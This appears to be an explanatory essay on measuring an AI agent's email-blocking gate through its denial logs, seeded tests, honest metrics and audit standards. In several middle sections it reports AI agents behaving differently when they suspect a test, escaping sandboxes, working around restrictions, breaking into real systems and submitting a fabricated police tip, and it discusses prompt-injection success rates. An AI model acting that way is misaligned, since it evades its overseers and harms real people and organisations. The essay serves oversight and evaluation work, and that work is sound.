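People behave differently if they know a test is coming. In April 2006, a security director in Minneapolis sent TSA's communications office an email titled "TEST WARNING", which contained notices between airport directors about tests of their security, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009) recounts that TSA then alerted its employees in a message describing the testers' appearance and how they would carry out the test. TSA's former head called this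 a mistake and denied any intent to tip off screeners. A screener who had read the message could have passed the test without being good at spotting an ordinary attacker.

AI models often suspect that they are being tested, even when no one has told them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual and never make the prohibited request. The gate would then have no denials, and the tester could not calculate its catch rate.

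Scripted requests avoid this problem because they involve no agent that could become suspicious. A program can send the 60 prohibited emails straight to the gate in the same format as the agent's tool calls. If the gate only compares addresses and files with a list, it will treat a scripted request the same as a real one with the same contents.

The problem can return if the gate bases its decision on more than the request. Anthropic's gate is a language model that reads the user's messages, so a script would have to supply a believable conversation, and the model might still treat an artificial one differently. The speed of a test can also affect the result. One system in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* includes a monitor that flags any sender making 60 or more requests a minute. The test program sent about 250 a second, so the monitor also flagged harmless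 requests, which raised the system's false-alarm rate.

Scripts also don't test what happens before a request reaches the gate. The harness might fail to pass on some tool calls, or the agent might write a program that sends the email by another route. In either case, the gate would still block all 60 scripted requests. The firm can test part of this earlier stage by having the harness replace one of the agent's real tool calls with a prohibited one. The call then passes through the live harness and the gate, and the agent doesn't have to choose to break the rules. This still wouldn't show which routes the agent would find on its own.

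Single scripted requests also don't test what happens after a denial. Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, because an agent that keeps trying may eventually find a version of the request that the gate allows. To test that safeguard, the firm needs runs in which the agent receives a real denial and decides what to do next.

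## What a denial says about the agent

A denial during real work is evidence about the agent as well as the gate. If the gate correctly stopped the draft contract on 6 May, something had already gone wrong by 15:40, because an agent that followed the policy would have waited for approval. The client can take some comfort that the gate held, but should also ask why the agent didn't wait.

### Denials as near misses

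Chemical plants have long counted events of this kind. A reactor may have an interlock, an automatic device that shuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. When the interlock operates, the plant's managers learn both that it works and that the pressure got out of control.

*Recommended Practice 754*, from the American Petroleum Institute (API), sorts safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover accidents that cross set thresholds, such as a large release of a hazardous substance. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, which API describes as events that progressed towards harm but stopped short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 consequence. Tier 4 measures how well the plant follows its own safety routines.

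The Center for Chemical Process Safety uses the same tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which grew partly out of the inquiries into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The guide counts a demand on a safety system as a near miss whether or not the system worked. For mechanical shutdown systems, it counts only demands that come from a valid signal, so a shutdown caused by a faulty sensor presumably wouldn't qualify. By that standard, the firm had 80 near misses in the quarter, and its 320 false denials are a maintenance problem.

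The firm would also have to add events that aren't in its denial log. CCPS treats the discovery of a disabled safety system, such as an interlock left in bypass, as a near miss. If the firm found that its gate had been off for a day in April, that would count as a near miss even if the agent had done nothing wrong that day.

Plants use the count mainly to find weaknesses. Large or rising numbers of near misses are a warning that something worse may follow, and the guide tells managers to trace them back to the weak part of the plant's management. How thoroughly they investigate should depend on what could have happened as well as what did. An attempt to send a client's accounts to a stranger therefore deserves a full investigation even though the gate stopped it, while an attempt to send a published brochure may not, yet both count equally in a total of 400. The trend also needs careful interpretation,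 because reports often rise at first when a company starts a near-miss programme and staff get better at noticing problems.

CCPS considers Tier 3 counts too specific to one site for comparisons between companies, and API intends them for internal use. Companies that sell gates are much more willing to publish denial counts, as Anthropic did with its figure of 10% of sessions at Gusto. A refinery manager who learned that one shift in ten had set off an emergency shutdown would want to know what was wrong with the refinery. The comparison is a little unfair, because a denied command is far less disruptive than a shutdown, and an operator may be content to let an agent try things and have the gate refuse some of them. Even then, the denials show how often the operator is relying on the gate.

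### Why the agent made the request

An entry with the reason "recipient not on the list of approvals" can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

The agent may simply have made a mistake. It might have confused two people with the same surname, or skipped the approval step. Clearer instructions or a better model may fix this. Until then, the agent could make the same mistake somewhere the firm has no gate.

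The agent may also have read a document that contained hostile instructions. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's early tests of a browser agent, in which 23.6% of 123 such attacks succeeded before the company added protections and 11.2% succeeded after. The tests by Trajectory Labs found that newer models resist far better. Such a denial means that somebody is attacking the firm and that the agent followed the attacker's instructions. The firm should search its other files for similar text, because the attacker's next attempt may involve an action that the gate doesn't check. The number of these denials also depends on how many people are attacking, so it can rise while the agent and the gate stay the same.

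If the rule is too strict or the list is out of date, the denial is not evidence of a fault in the agent. Operators sometimes accept such errors on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity filters, so the filters will keep blocking some harmless uses. False denials can still affect safety, for example if frustrated staff push for exemptions that are too broad.

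The most worrying possibility is that the agent knowingly tried to break the rule. In test scenarios that Anthropic describes, models pursued aims of their own against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code. One confirmed case of this at the firm would matter more than dozens of mistakes. A gate's success against mistakes is weak evidence that it would stop an agent looking for gaps. Such an agent might also avoid the gate whenever it could, so a low number of denials would offer little reassurance.

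All of these can produce the same log entry. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the user's instructions, the documents the agent had read and, if possible, its reasoning before the request. The reviewer can also change one fact and run the task again. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Those instructions make an honest mistake plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation. It did so while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

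The firm could similarly test the draft contract case by removing a suspicious paragraph from the file and running the agent again. If the agent no longer tries to send the contract, hostile instructions are the likely cause of the earlier attempt. Since agents vary from run to run, the firm would need to test both versions several times.

### When the model changes

The expected number of correct denials is the number of prohibited attempts multiplied by the catch rate, so a new model can change the count even if the gate stays the same. Recent versions of Claude differ enough for this to matter. Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from everything outside it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape. According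 to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

Suppose the firm's agent made 100 prohibited attempts last quarter and the gate caught 80% of them. If a new model reduced attempts in the same proportion as in Anthropic's test, the agent would make about 8, and the gate would log about 6 correct denials instead of 80. The 320 false denials would remain, so the log would shrink only from 400 entries to about 326. The gate might look much worse because so few of its denials would be correct.

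The firm would be much safer, because it would miss one or two violations instead of 20. To match that with the old model, it would have to raise the gate's catch rate from 80% to about 98%.

Real use may not follow the test so closely. Anthropic's percentages are shares of scenarios, and an agent can make many of the requests recorded in a denial log during a single scenario. The violations that a better model still attempts might also be harder to catch. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the firm would expect about 3 correct denials a quarter instead of 6. But it could hardly tell that the rate had fallen, because a gate that still caught 80% would log 3 or fewer in about one quarter out of every eight. As agents improve, their denials become less informative about the gate, and the firm has to rely more on seeded tests.

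Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how this changes the model's behavior. These audits were separate from the sandbox tests, but if suspicion also made Mythos 5.2 more careful in the sandbox, prohibited attempts might fall by much less in real use than in those tests.

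Operators may also change the gate when they change the model. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. A customer who moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore see more blocks even if both models attempted the same actions.

| Change in denials | Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
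|---|---|---|
| Rise | The agent attempts more prohibited actions | Correct denials per 1,000 tasks, by model version |
| Rise | More documents contain hostile instructions | Documents the agent read before each denied request |
| Rise | The rules are stricter | Last quarter's requests, run through both policy versions |
| Rise | The gate covers another tool | Dated configuration and denials by tool |
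| Rise | The agent retries more often | Identifiers linking the attempts in each task |
| Fall | The agent attempts fewer prohibited actions | Requests from both models on the same tasks |
| Fall | The gate misses more | Results of the same seeded test, before and after |
| Fall | The agent uses another route | Network and file monitoring outside the gate |
| Fall | The gate or its log has stopped working | Number of allowed requests, and an outside ledger |

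Several of these changes can happen in the same week. The firm can avoid much of the confusion by updating the model and the policy at different times and repeating the seeded test after each update.

### What the agent does next

The log entry for 15:40 would be the same whatever the agent did after the gate blocked its email with the draft contract. The agent could have stopped and told M. Ortega that the email hadn't been sent, or asked Ortega to get the address approved. It could also have tried again with a different file name, or put the contract on a public web page.

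Stopping after a denial is safe, and so is asking a person, provided that person knows what the gate refused and why. If the agent retries, linking the log entries for the denial and the retry would show whether the retry was a proper correction. If the agent switches to a route that the gate doesn't cover, the log looks the same as if it had given up.

An operator can end the task instead of letting the agent choose whether to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its testing environments that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This limits the damage, but the operator doesn't find out whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

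Agents don't always stop when something blocks their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task, as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company considers the real-world impact minimal. These incidents can't show how common the behavior is, and many of the obstacles were not gates. But a denial puts an agent in much the same position, because its task is unfinished and one way of finishing it is blocked.

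The agent's next step can be much more serious than the one that failed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's tool that it needed for a harmless scientific analysis, and then ran commands on the university's server. Models also differ in whether they stop on their own. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the newest of the models involved in the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July stopped when it realised it was on the public internet, while its predecessors had not.

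The false police tip is different because Claude had no obstacle to work around. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, made up a witness's account and submitted it. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A gate that enforced those instructions might well have allowed the tip, leaving no denial to investigate.

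Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police in October. The police then found it in their website's records, where it had gone to spam. Both organisations had held a record of the tip for ten weeks without noticing. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its report in its tests, and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable.

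Searching every run for such cases is a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million which that scan flagged, and found no others as severe. The firm can start by reading what happened after each of its 80 correct denials, which is a much smaller job. This wouldn't find a case like the police tip, but it would cover the tasks in which the agent is known to have run into a limit.

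The firm should count results by task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) similarly counts whole runs, and reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43. Suppose the firm's 80 correct denials came from 50 tasks. In 46 of them, the agent stopped, or got approval and finished the work properly. In the other four, it got the file out by a route that the gate doesn't cover, so four clients' files leaked even though the gate blocked all 80 emails. The firm should therefore follow each episode to the end of the task, using records from outside the gate, before it counts the denial as a success.

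## How true records can be made to flatter a control

The total number of denials in the firm's log can mislead a client even if the log is accurate and complete, because the firm writes the gate's rules, decides what counts as one denial and picks the period it reports. If clients judge the gate by the number of denials, the firm has a reason to make these choices in ways that raise that number.

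Economists call this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks adopted certain monetary measures as targets and the measures stopped tracking inflation, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1997. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal, and found that the kind of effect stays the same if extreme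 values of both the gap and the goal are rare. The gap between the number of denials and the harm prevented can be enormous, since one rule against a harmless kind of email can add thousands of denials without preventing any harm.

A high count of denials usually benefits the vendor and a safety team that has to justify its budget. The firm might want a high count to show clients that the control is active, or a low one to show that the agent behaves well. An auditor has less at stake in the number's size, but may prefer a total that is easy to check over a catch rate that takes weeks to establish.

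Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has a Fraud Prevention System that looks for improper claims. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had to certify the system's savings for the first three years. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) certified $454 million in savings that the system "identified" in 2014, but only $133 million that the government could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying. CMS, which runs the system, advertised a 10-to-1 return based on the larger figure, according to Health Data Management's *Updated Procedures Needed for Medicare Fraud Prevention System*. The inspector general put the return at $2.84 per dollar. CMS replied that it would still base decisions about expansion mainly on identified savings, because recovering the money depends on many other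 processes.

### Changing the rules

The easiest way to raise the number of logged denials is to forbid something harmless that the agent does often. Suppose version 13 of the firm's policy bans meeting invitations, and the agent tries to send 3,000 of them in a quarter. The gate blocks them all, so the log grows from 400 entries to 3,400. A reviewer who compares each denial with the policy will find that 91% were correct, up from 20%. If the agent also made its usual 100 attempts to send files without approval, the catch rate rises from 80% to 99%, because the gate has now stopped 3,080 of 3,100 prohibited requests while missing the same 20 as before. Separate figures for each rule would show that the catch rate for client files is still 80%.

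Something similar happened at US airports when TSA banned lighters in April 2005. The counts below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *3-2 Prohibited Items Intercepted at U.S. Airport Screening Checkpoints* (2011).

| Items intercepted | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prohibited items | 7,089,599 | 15,887,596 | 13,711,759 | 6,516,022 |
| "Other", including lighters from April 2005 | 717,754 | 10,345,260 | 11,797,145 | 5,245,558 |
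| Scissors and other cutting tools, except knives and box cutters | 3,567,731 | 3,276,691 | 163,419 | 101,387 |
| Firearms | 650 | 2,217 | 2,075 | 1,416 |

The total more than doubled in 2005, and the "other" category accounts for the whole increase. By 2007 screeners were collecting more than 22,000 lighters a day (TSA, 2007). CBS News reported that TSA's administrator said this hadn't meant much for security. The count could have grown without anyone intending to inflate it. Congress had required a ban on butane lighters, and TSA extended it to all lighters because screeners couldn't easily tell them apart.

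Removing a rule has the opposite effect. TSA allowed small scissors again in December 2005, and interceptions of cutting tools fell by 95% the next year. It stopped enforcing the ban on ordinary lighters in August 2007, then listed the fall in surrendered lighters among the benefits. *Transportation Security Administration's Suspension of the Butane Lighter Ban Onboard Commercial Aircraft* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that the number had fallen by 98.5%. The fall did save money on disposal, but it doesn't show that passengers had stopped carrying lighters.

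A firm can make a leak disappear from its statistics by dropping a rule. Suppose 25 of the agent's 100 prohibited attempts involve files altered after approval. The gate catches 8 of these, along with 72 of the other 75. If the firm drops the rule on altered files and the agent makes the same requests next quarter, the catch rate rises from 80% to 96%, because only the other 75 attempts still count as prohibited. But all 25 altered files now reach outsiders, instead of 17. An auditor can expose this by running the new quarter's requests through the old version of the policy.

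The firm could also keep the same rules but set the gate to block more requests. Many gates that rely on a model's judgement have a threshold for how suspicious a request must look before the gate blocks it. If the firm's gate had one, lowering it might raise denials from 400 to 2,000 and correct denials from 80 to 84. The vendor could truthfully report five times as many blocks. The gate would stop four more violations, but it would also block 1,916 proper emails instead of 320. A reviewer who checked 100 random denials would expect to find about 4 correct ones, compared with 20 at the old setting.

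False denials inflated Medicare's estimates too. *CMS Working on Predictive Modeling System to Combat Fraud* (Policy & Medicine, 2013) reports that the inspector general asked CMS to adjust its estimates for legitimate claims from providers it had expelled and for denied claims it might eventually pay.

### Changing what counts as one denial

In 2017, six people allegedly threw rocks, sticks and bottles at seven US Border Patrol agents in South Texas. By the FBI's standard, this was seven assaults. CNN (2018) reports that Customs and Border Protection multiplied seven agents by six attackers and three kinds of projectile, and recorded 126. According to The Intercept (2018), the agency's total for that year was 786 assaults, up 73%. This one incident made up more than a third of the increase.

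The firm could count in the same way. An email with three unapproved files and two unapproved addresses breaks the policy in six combinations, so if the agent retries four times, one task yields 30 "blocked violations". Each block happened, but a reader would imagine 30 separate attempts. If the firm used the identifiers that link requests to tasks and reported both totals, readers could see the repetition. The Congressional Research Service's *Border Security Metrics Between Ports of Entry* describes a comparable figure in US border statistics, the share of people whom border agents caught more than once.

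Denials of test requests can far outnumber denials of real ones. If the firm sent its 60 seeded requests through the gate every night, it would add 5,460 correct denials over a 91-day quarter. Frequent testing is good practice, but if the firm includes these denials in its total, 95% of its denials will be correct and almost none will concern anything the agent did. Labeling every test request keeps test denials separate from real ones, and an auditor can check the labels against the test schedule.

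The vendors of two controls can also count the same block. Suppose the mail server would have refused 30 of the 80 prohibited emails anyway, because the addresses were on its own blocklist. The gate's vendor reports 80 blocks and the mail server's vendor reports 30, so the firm appears to have stopped 110 emails. GAO's *Drug Control* (2002) looked at 26 cocaine seizures that agencies had publicised, and found that the Coast Guard and the Customs Service had both counted 16 of them as their own. Officials defended this by saying that many seizures would have failed without every agency involved. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but it means the agencies' totals can't be added together, so the government keeps a separate database that counts each seizure once. The firm should credit the gate with only the 50 emails that the mail server would have let through.

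A firm with several deployments can report only the best one. Suppose the gate catches 38 of 40 prohibited emails in the London office (95%) and 42 of 60 in the Leeds office (70%). The rate for the whole firm is 80%, but the firm can report the 95%. A vendor can also report only a quarter when the gate happened to do well. A reader can check for both by asking for results from every deployment over the whole period.

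A firm that prefers a low count of denials can set the gate to return "approval needed" instead of "denied". If nobody approves an agent's request to send an email, the email is never sent and the log contains no denial. An auditor would have to count the requests that expired unanswered.

### What a count of blocks measures

The US standards agency NIST's guidance on choosing security measures, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), separates implementation measures, which track whether controls are in place, from effectiveness measures, which evaluate how well they work and whether they achieve the desired result. Efficiency measures cover how quickly a control gives useful results, and impact measures concern the organisation's wider goals, such as costs, penalties and public trust.

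For the firm, the share of email requests that pass through the gate would measure implementation, and the catch rate in a seeded test would measure effectiveness. The number of client files that leaked, and the cost of those leaks, would measure impact. The count of 400 denials is best treated as evidence of implementation, since it shows that the gate was in place and acting on requests. It is a mistake to present the count as a measure of effectiveness, or to multiply it by the cost of a typical leak and call the result savings.

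DHS made a subtler version of this mistake with EINSTEIN, which monitors federal agencies' internet traffic and blocks some of it. One official measure was the percentage of known malicious traffic that the system prevented from causing harm. GAO's *Information Security*, a January 2016 audit, concluded that this measure would track whether countermeasures engaged, but not necessarily how effective they were. DHS had paired each of its 389 threat indicators with a countermeasure, so the measure apparently left out attacks that matched no indicator, and the system could have scored 100% while missing all of them. DHS agreed with the criticism and was already retiring the measure.

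GAO also compared EINSTEIN's detection rules with 489 known vulnerabilities in common software and found that they covered 29 at least partly. Officials replied that the system was meant to stop foreign governments' hackers, not to cover everything. That may be a fair defence, but agencies could not have learned from a count of blocks how much they still had to cover themselves.

Drug seizures and border arrests have the same weakness. GAO wrote in 2002 that the amount of drugs seized has "limited utility" as a measure of effectiveness, because it can rise when enforcement improves or when smugglers ship more. GAO later reported that DHS had nonetheless adopted the number of arrests on the southwest border as an interim measure of border security at the end of fiscal year 2010. Congress has since required measures that take account of people who got through, but DHS still can't produce one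 for official border crossings. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains that the inspection programme behind that measure had too small a sample, and that officials said it would not run in fiscal year 2026.

### Honest misreadings

Many misleading figures come from people who don't intend to mislead. A dashboard might show that denials rose from 400 last quarter to 600 this quarter, and a manager might conclude that the agent is getting worse. But if requests rose from 200,000 to 400,000 over the same period, the denial rate fell from 2 per thousand requests to 1.5.

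Showing a large total beside the number of blocks doesn't help if the two cover different traffic. A DHS briefing on EINSTEIN, hosted by the federal networking research programme NITRD, showed daily averages of 9 billion traffic records, 33,900 alerts and 1,000 blocks. But the sensors covered about 93% of government traffic, while the blocking service covered about 47% of users, so dividing the blocks by the traffic records would give a meaningless rate.

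EINSTEIN's managers also told GAO that the number of warnings they sent to agencies showed the system's value. Five agencies acknowledged receiving 56 of these warnings. They considered only 31 timely and useful, and seven were false alarms.

False alarms also tire reviewers. The firm's reviewer finds four mistaken denials for every correct one, and may start to assume that the next is a mistake too. If staff then add the blocked address to the approved list without looking closely, the gate will allow the next prohibited email to that address. Anthropic's paid testers similarly became less careful as the prompts continued. TSA argued that ending the lighter ban had freed screeners to look for bombs, and nine of the ten airport security directors GAO interviewed had seen such a shift. GAO couldn't confirm that detection had improved as a result, because TSA had introduced new training, drills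 and equipment around the same time.

### Disclosures that make flattery costly

Four disclosures would make the firm's total considerably harder to game. A sceptic might answer that people can game any measure, so the firm may as well publish its total and let clients discount it, but some numbers are much easier to game than others.

A policy history lists every version of the rules and the gate's settings, with dates and the number of denials under each rule. It would show the ban on meeting invitations, the dropped rule on altered files and the lower threshold. The airport statistics are a good model because their notes give the dates when the rules on scissors and lighters changed.

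Request totals for each tool, office and week, with test traffic counted separately, would let a client calculate rates and notice a missing office. The totals would also have to include requests that expired while waiting for approval.

Someone who doesn't benefit from the count should also review a random sample of the firm's denials. If 20 out of 100 are correct, the share of all denials that are correct is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that the gate mostly blocks proper emails. The reviewer should rate how much harm each blocked email would have done, because blocking a harmless meeting invitation counts as correct under a policy that bans invitations.

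The firm should set its counting rules before the quarter starts, including how it treats retries, tests and blocks that another control would have made. Schroeder and colleagues recommend documenting each measure's scope, formula, timing and data source and, where possible, having someone other than the data's owner collect it.

A firm that makes all four disclosures can't report a flattering number without also publishing the evidence against that number or falsifying a record, and outside copies may expose the falsification. The disclosures still don't replace a seeded test.

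Fixed definitions don't guarantee compliance either. Congress defined 43 border security measures in law. DHS's latest report included 40 of them, and GAO found that 19 of those differed from the legal definition in scope or calculation. For instance, DHS left out maritime threats beyond the main smuggling routes, reasoning that few drugs reach the United States that way. But GAO could identify these differences only because the definitions were public.

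Someone also has to keep requiring the better figure. The law required certified savings figures for Medicare's fraud prevention system only for its first three years. HHS OIG found that CMS still relied mainly on identified savings in its reports after that, although only about 10% of the identified amount for two major types of action had counted as savings after adjustment.

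## How auditors test whether a control operated

A client who received all four of the firm's disclosures might still want an independent check of them. Accountants have done such checks for decades, because a company's accounts depend on controls such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. As with the gate, the company that runs the controls usually also keeps the records of them.

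The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for auditors of companies listed in the US. Its *AS 2201* (2007) covers audits of controls over financial reporting. Most of its rules on evidence also work well for an email gate, although the standard doesn't cover one.

### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when operated as described. It has operating effectiveness if it did operate that way, either on a specific date or over a period.

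The firm's objective is that no client file goes to an outsider without approval. If the gate ignores attachments inside a compressed folder, it has a deficiency in design, because it would let an unapproved file through even when working as intended. If the gate checks compressed folders but an engineer switched it off for a day in April, it has a deficiency in operation.

Auditors often assess a control's design with a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish and questioning staff at each step. At the firm, an auditor could follow an email from the user's instruction to the agent's tool call, then to the gate's decision, and finally to the mail server. The auditor could also ask how else a file could get out, and might learn that the agent can run scripts, which the gate doesn't check.

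### One date or a whole period

The firm's client is more likely to see an auditor's report than a raw log. Many technology companies hire an accounting firm to examine their controls, such as those over security and confidentiality, and issue a SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

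AS 2201 makes the same distinction for reports on outside companies that process a client's financial transactions. A report that contains no tests of the controls provides no evidence that they operated. Type 1 reports contain no such tests, so a Type 1 report on the gate, dated 30 June, would give the client very little evidence about whether the gate was working on 6 May.

For a Type 2 report, an auditor needs evidence from across the period, and dated denials are an obvious source. Denials on 6 May and 20 May show that the gate was running on both days, but not that it ran continuously between them. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010), since renumbered and amended, requires evidence that a control was effective during the entire period in which the auditor relies on it.

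Policy changes complicate testing. Suppose the firm replaced version 12 of its policy in early June. Under AS 2201, an auditor giving an opinion as of 31 August could test only the new version, if it had been running long enough. But a client whose files the agent handled in May needs tests of version 12.

A report can also be out of date by the time a client reads it. If a long time has passed since the tests, AS 2201 requires the auditor relying on the report to ask what has changed. For the firm's agent, a new model or an extra tool would be a good reason to test again.

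### Four kinds of test

The PCAOB lists four kinds of test, in order from the least evidence to the most that auditors can ordinarily expect from them.

| Test | Example for the email gate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask an engineer whether the gate ran all quarter | Whether the engineer is right |
| Observation | Watch the gate refuse an email | Whether it works at other times |
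| Inspection | Read the denial log and the policy history | Whether the records are accurate and complete |
| Re-performance | Apply the policy independently to past requests | Whether any requests are missing |

Inquiry, which means asking people about a control, is not sufficient evidence on its own that the control is effective. An auditor who reads the denial log is inspecting documentation, which is stronger evidence than a manager's word that the gate works. That ranking seems right here, since a manager may not know if the gate crashed one weekend.

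Re-performance ranks higher still. For the draft contract, the auditor would take the recipient and the content hash from request 8841, find the list of approvals as it stood at 15:40 on 6 May, and work out from version 12 of the policy whether the gate should have refused the request. The auditor can do this only if the log contains those details and the firm keeps old versions of the list.

NIST SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls, describes three assessment methods. Assessors can examine documents, mechanisms and activities; interview people; or test a mechanism by running it under set conditions and comparing the result with what they expected. Reading the denial log counts as examination, and sending the gate a prohibited email counts as a test. NIST doesn't rank the methods, and assessors choose how deeply and widely to apply each one based on how much assurance they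 need.

The firm may already have run its own seeded tests. AS 2201 lets auditors use work by company staff who are competent and objective, but not by people with little objectivity, even if they are highly competent. The internal audit department might qualify, but the gate's vendor probably wouldn't, and an auditor should hesitate to rely on tests by the engineers who built the gate.

### When the auditor finds no errors

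The fact that no client has ever reported a leak doesn't show that the firm's control works, because its agent may never have tried to send an unapproved file. Similarly, Appendix B of AS 2201 doesn't let financial auditors infer that a control is effective because they checked a company's accounts directly and found no errors. The accounts might be correct because nobody made a mistake that year. Auditors have to test the control itself, although a lack of errors can influence how much testing they decide to do.

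A control can also be deficient before anything has gone wrong. Auditors judge its severity by how likely the control is to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not one has occurred. The firm's auditor should therefore report that scripts can bypass the gate, even if the agent has never used one to send a file.

A single failure doesn't prove that a control is ineffective. AS 2201 allows some deviations because controls over financial reporting aim for reasonable rather than absolute assurance. This tolerance suits invoices better than the firm's emails, since a company can correct a wrong payment but can't undo the disclosure of a client's accounts to a stranger. Under the standard, auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. Zhao's verdicts have the same asymmetry, since one violation is enough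 for "contradicted".

### Automated controls

A program that applies fixed rules doesn't make mistakes from fatigue or carelessness, so Appendix B lets auditors use a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without repeating those tests if the program hasn't changed and the company has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

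This could work for a gate that only compares recipients and content hashes with a list. A few dozen well-chosen requests would show how it handles each kind of email, and the auditor would then mostly check whether anyone had changed the software. The denial log would add little evidence, since a changed gate can still deny requests.

The auditor would also have to check the data that the gate uses. The PCAOB gives the example of a correct program that miscalculates interest because its table of rates contains an error. The firm's list of approvals has the same role as that table. If somebody added an entry that matched every address, the gate would stop refusing unapproved recipients even though its code had not changed.

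A change in the business can also stop a control from working. Appendix B describes a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts and fails when negative ones appear. This is one reason to set a new baseline periodically. The firm would have a similar problem if its agent began emailing links to files instead of attaching them.

Benchmarking is much less suitable for a gate like Anthropic's, where a language model judges each request. Under AS 2201, a control's complexity and the judgement it requires affect its risk, and benchmarking is better suited to stable programs. Anthropic has already changed its gate in response to attacks by outside testers. Even if the model stays the same, a correct decision on one request is weak evidence that it will judge a differently worded one correctly. An auditor would need many varied test requests and would have to repeat the test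 after each significant update.

### Starting from the right records

Most of the evidence about the gate comes from the firm's own systems. AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who use company information to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over both, and to consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. The PCAOB standard from 2010 warns that when information exists only in electronic form and the controls over it are weak, there may be a greater risk that someone will improperly create or alter it without detection. Denials are especially exposed to this risk because there is no delivered email to compare with the record.

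Zhao notes that international auditing standards distinguish between occurrence (the recorded events really happened) and completeness (no events are missing from the record). To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the record and looks for independent evidence of each. To test completeness, the auditor starts with an independent source and checks that its events appear in the record.

The starting point also determines whether an audit can find the gate's failures.

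| Starting point | Comparison | What the auditor can find | What the auditor will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials in the firm's log | Outside ledger of the agent's requests, and the approvals | Invented denials and false denials | Every missed violation |
| Email requests in the outside ledger | Approvals and the gate's decisions | Prohibited requests that the gate allowed, and missing denials | Emails sent by script |
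| Deliveries on the mail server | Approvals | Unapproved emails that went out, including those sent by script | Files posted on a public web page |

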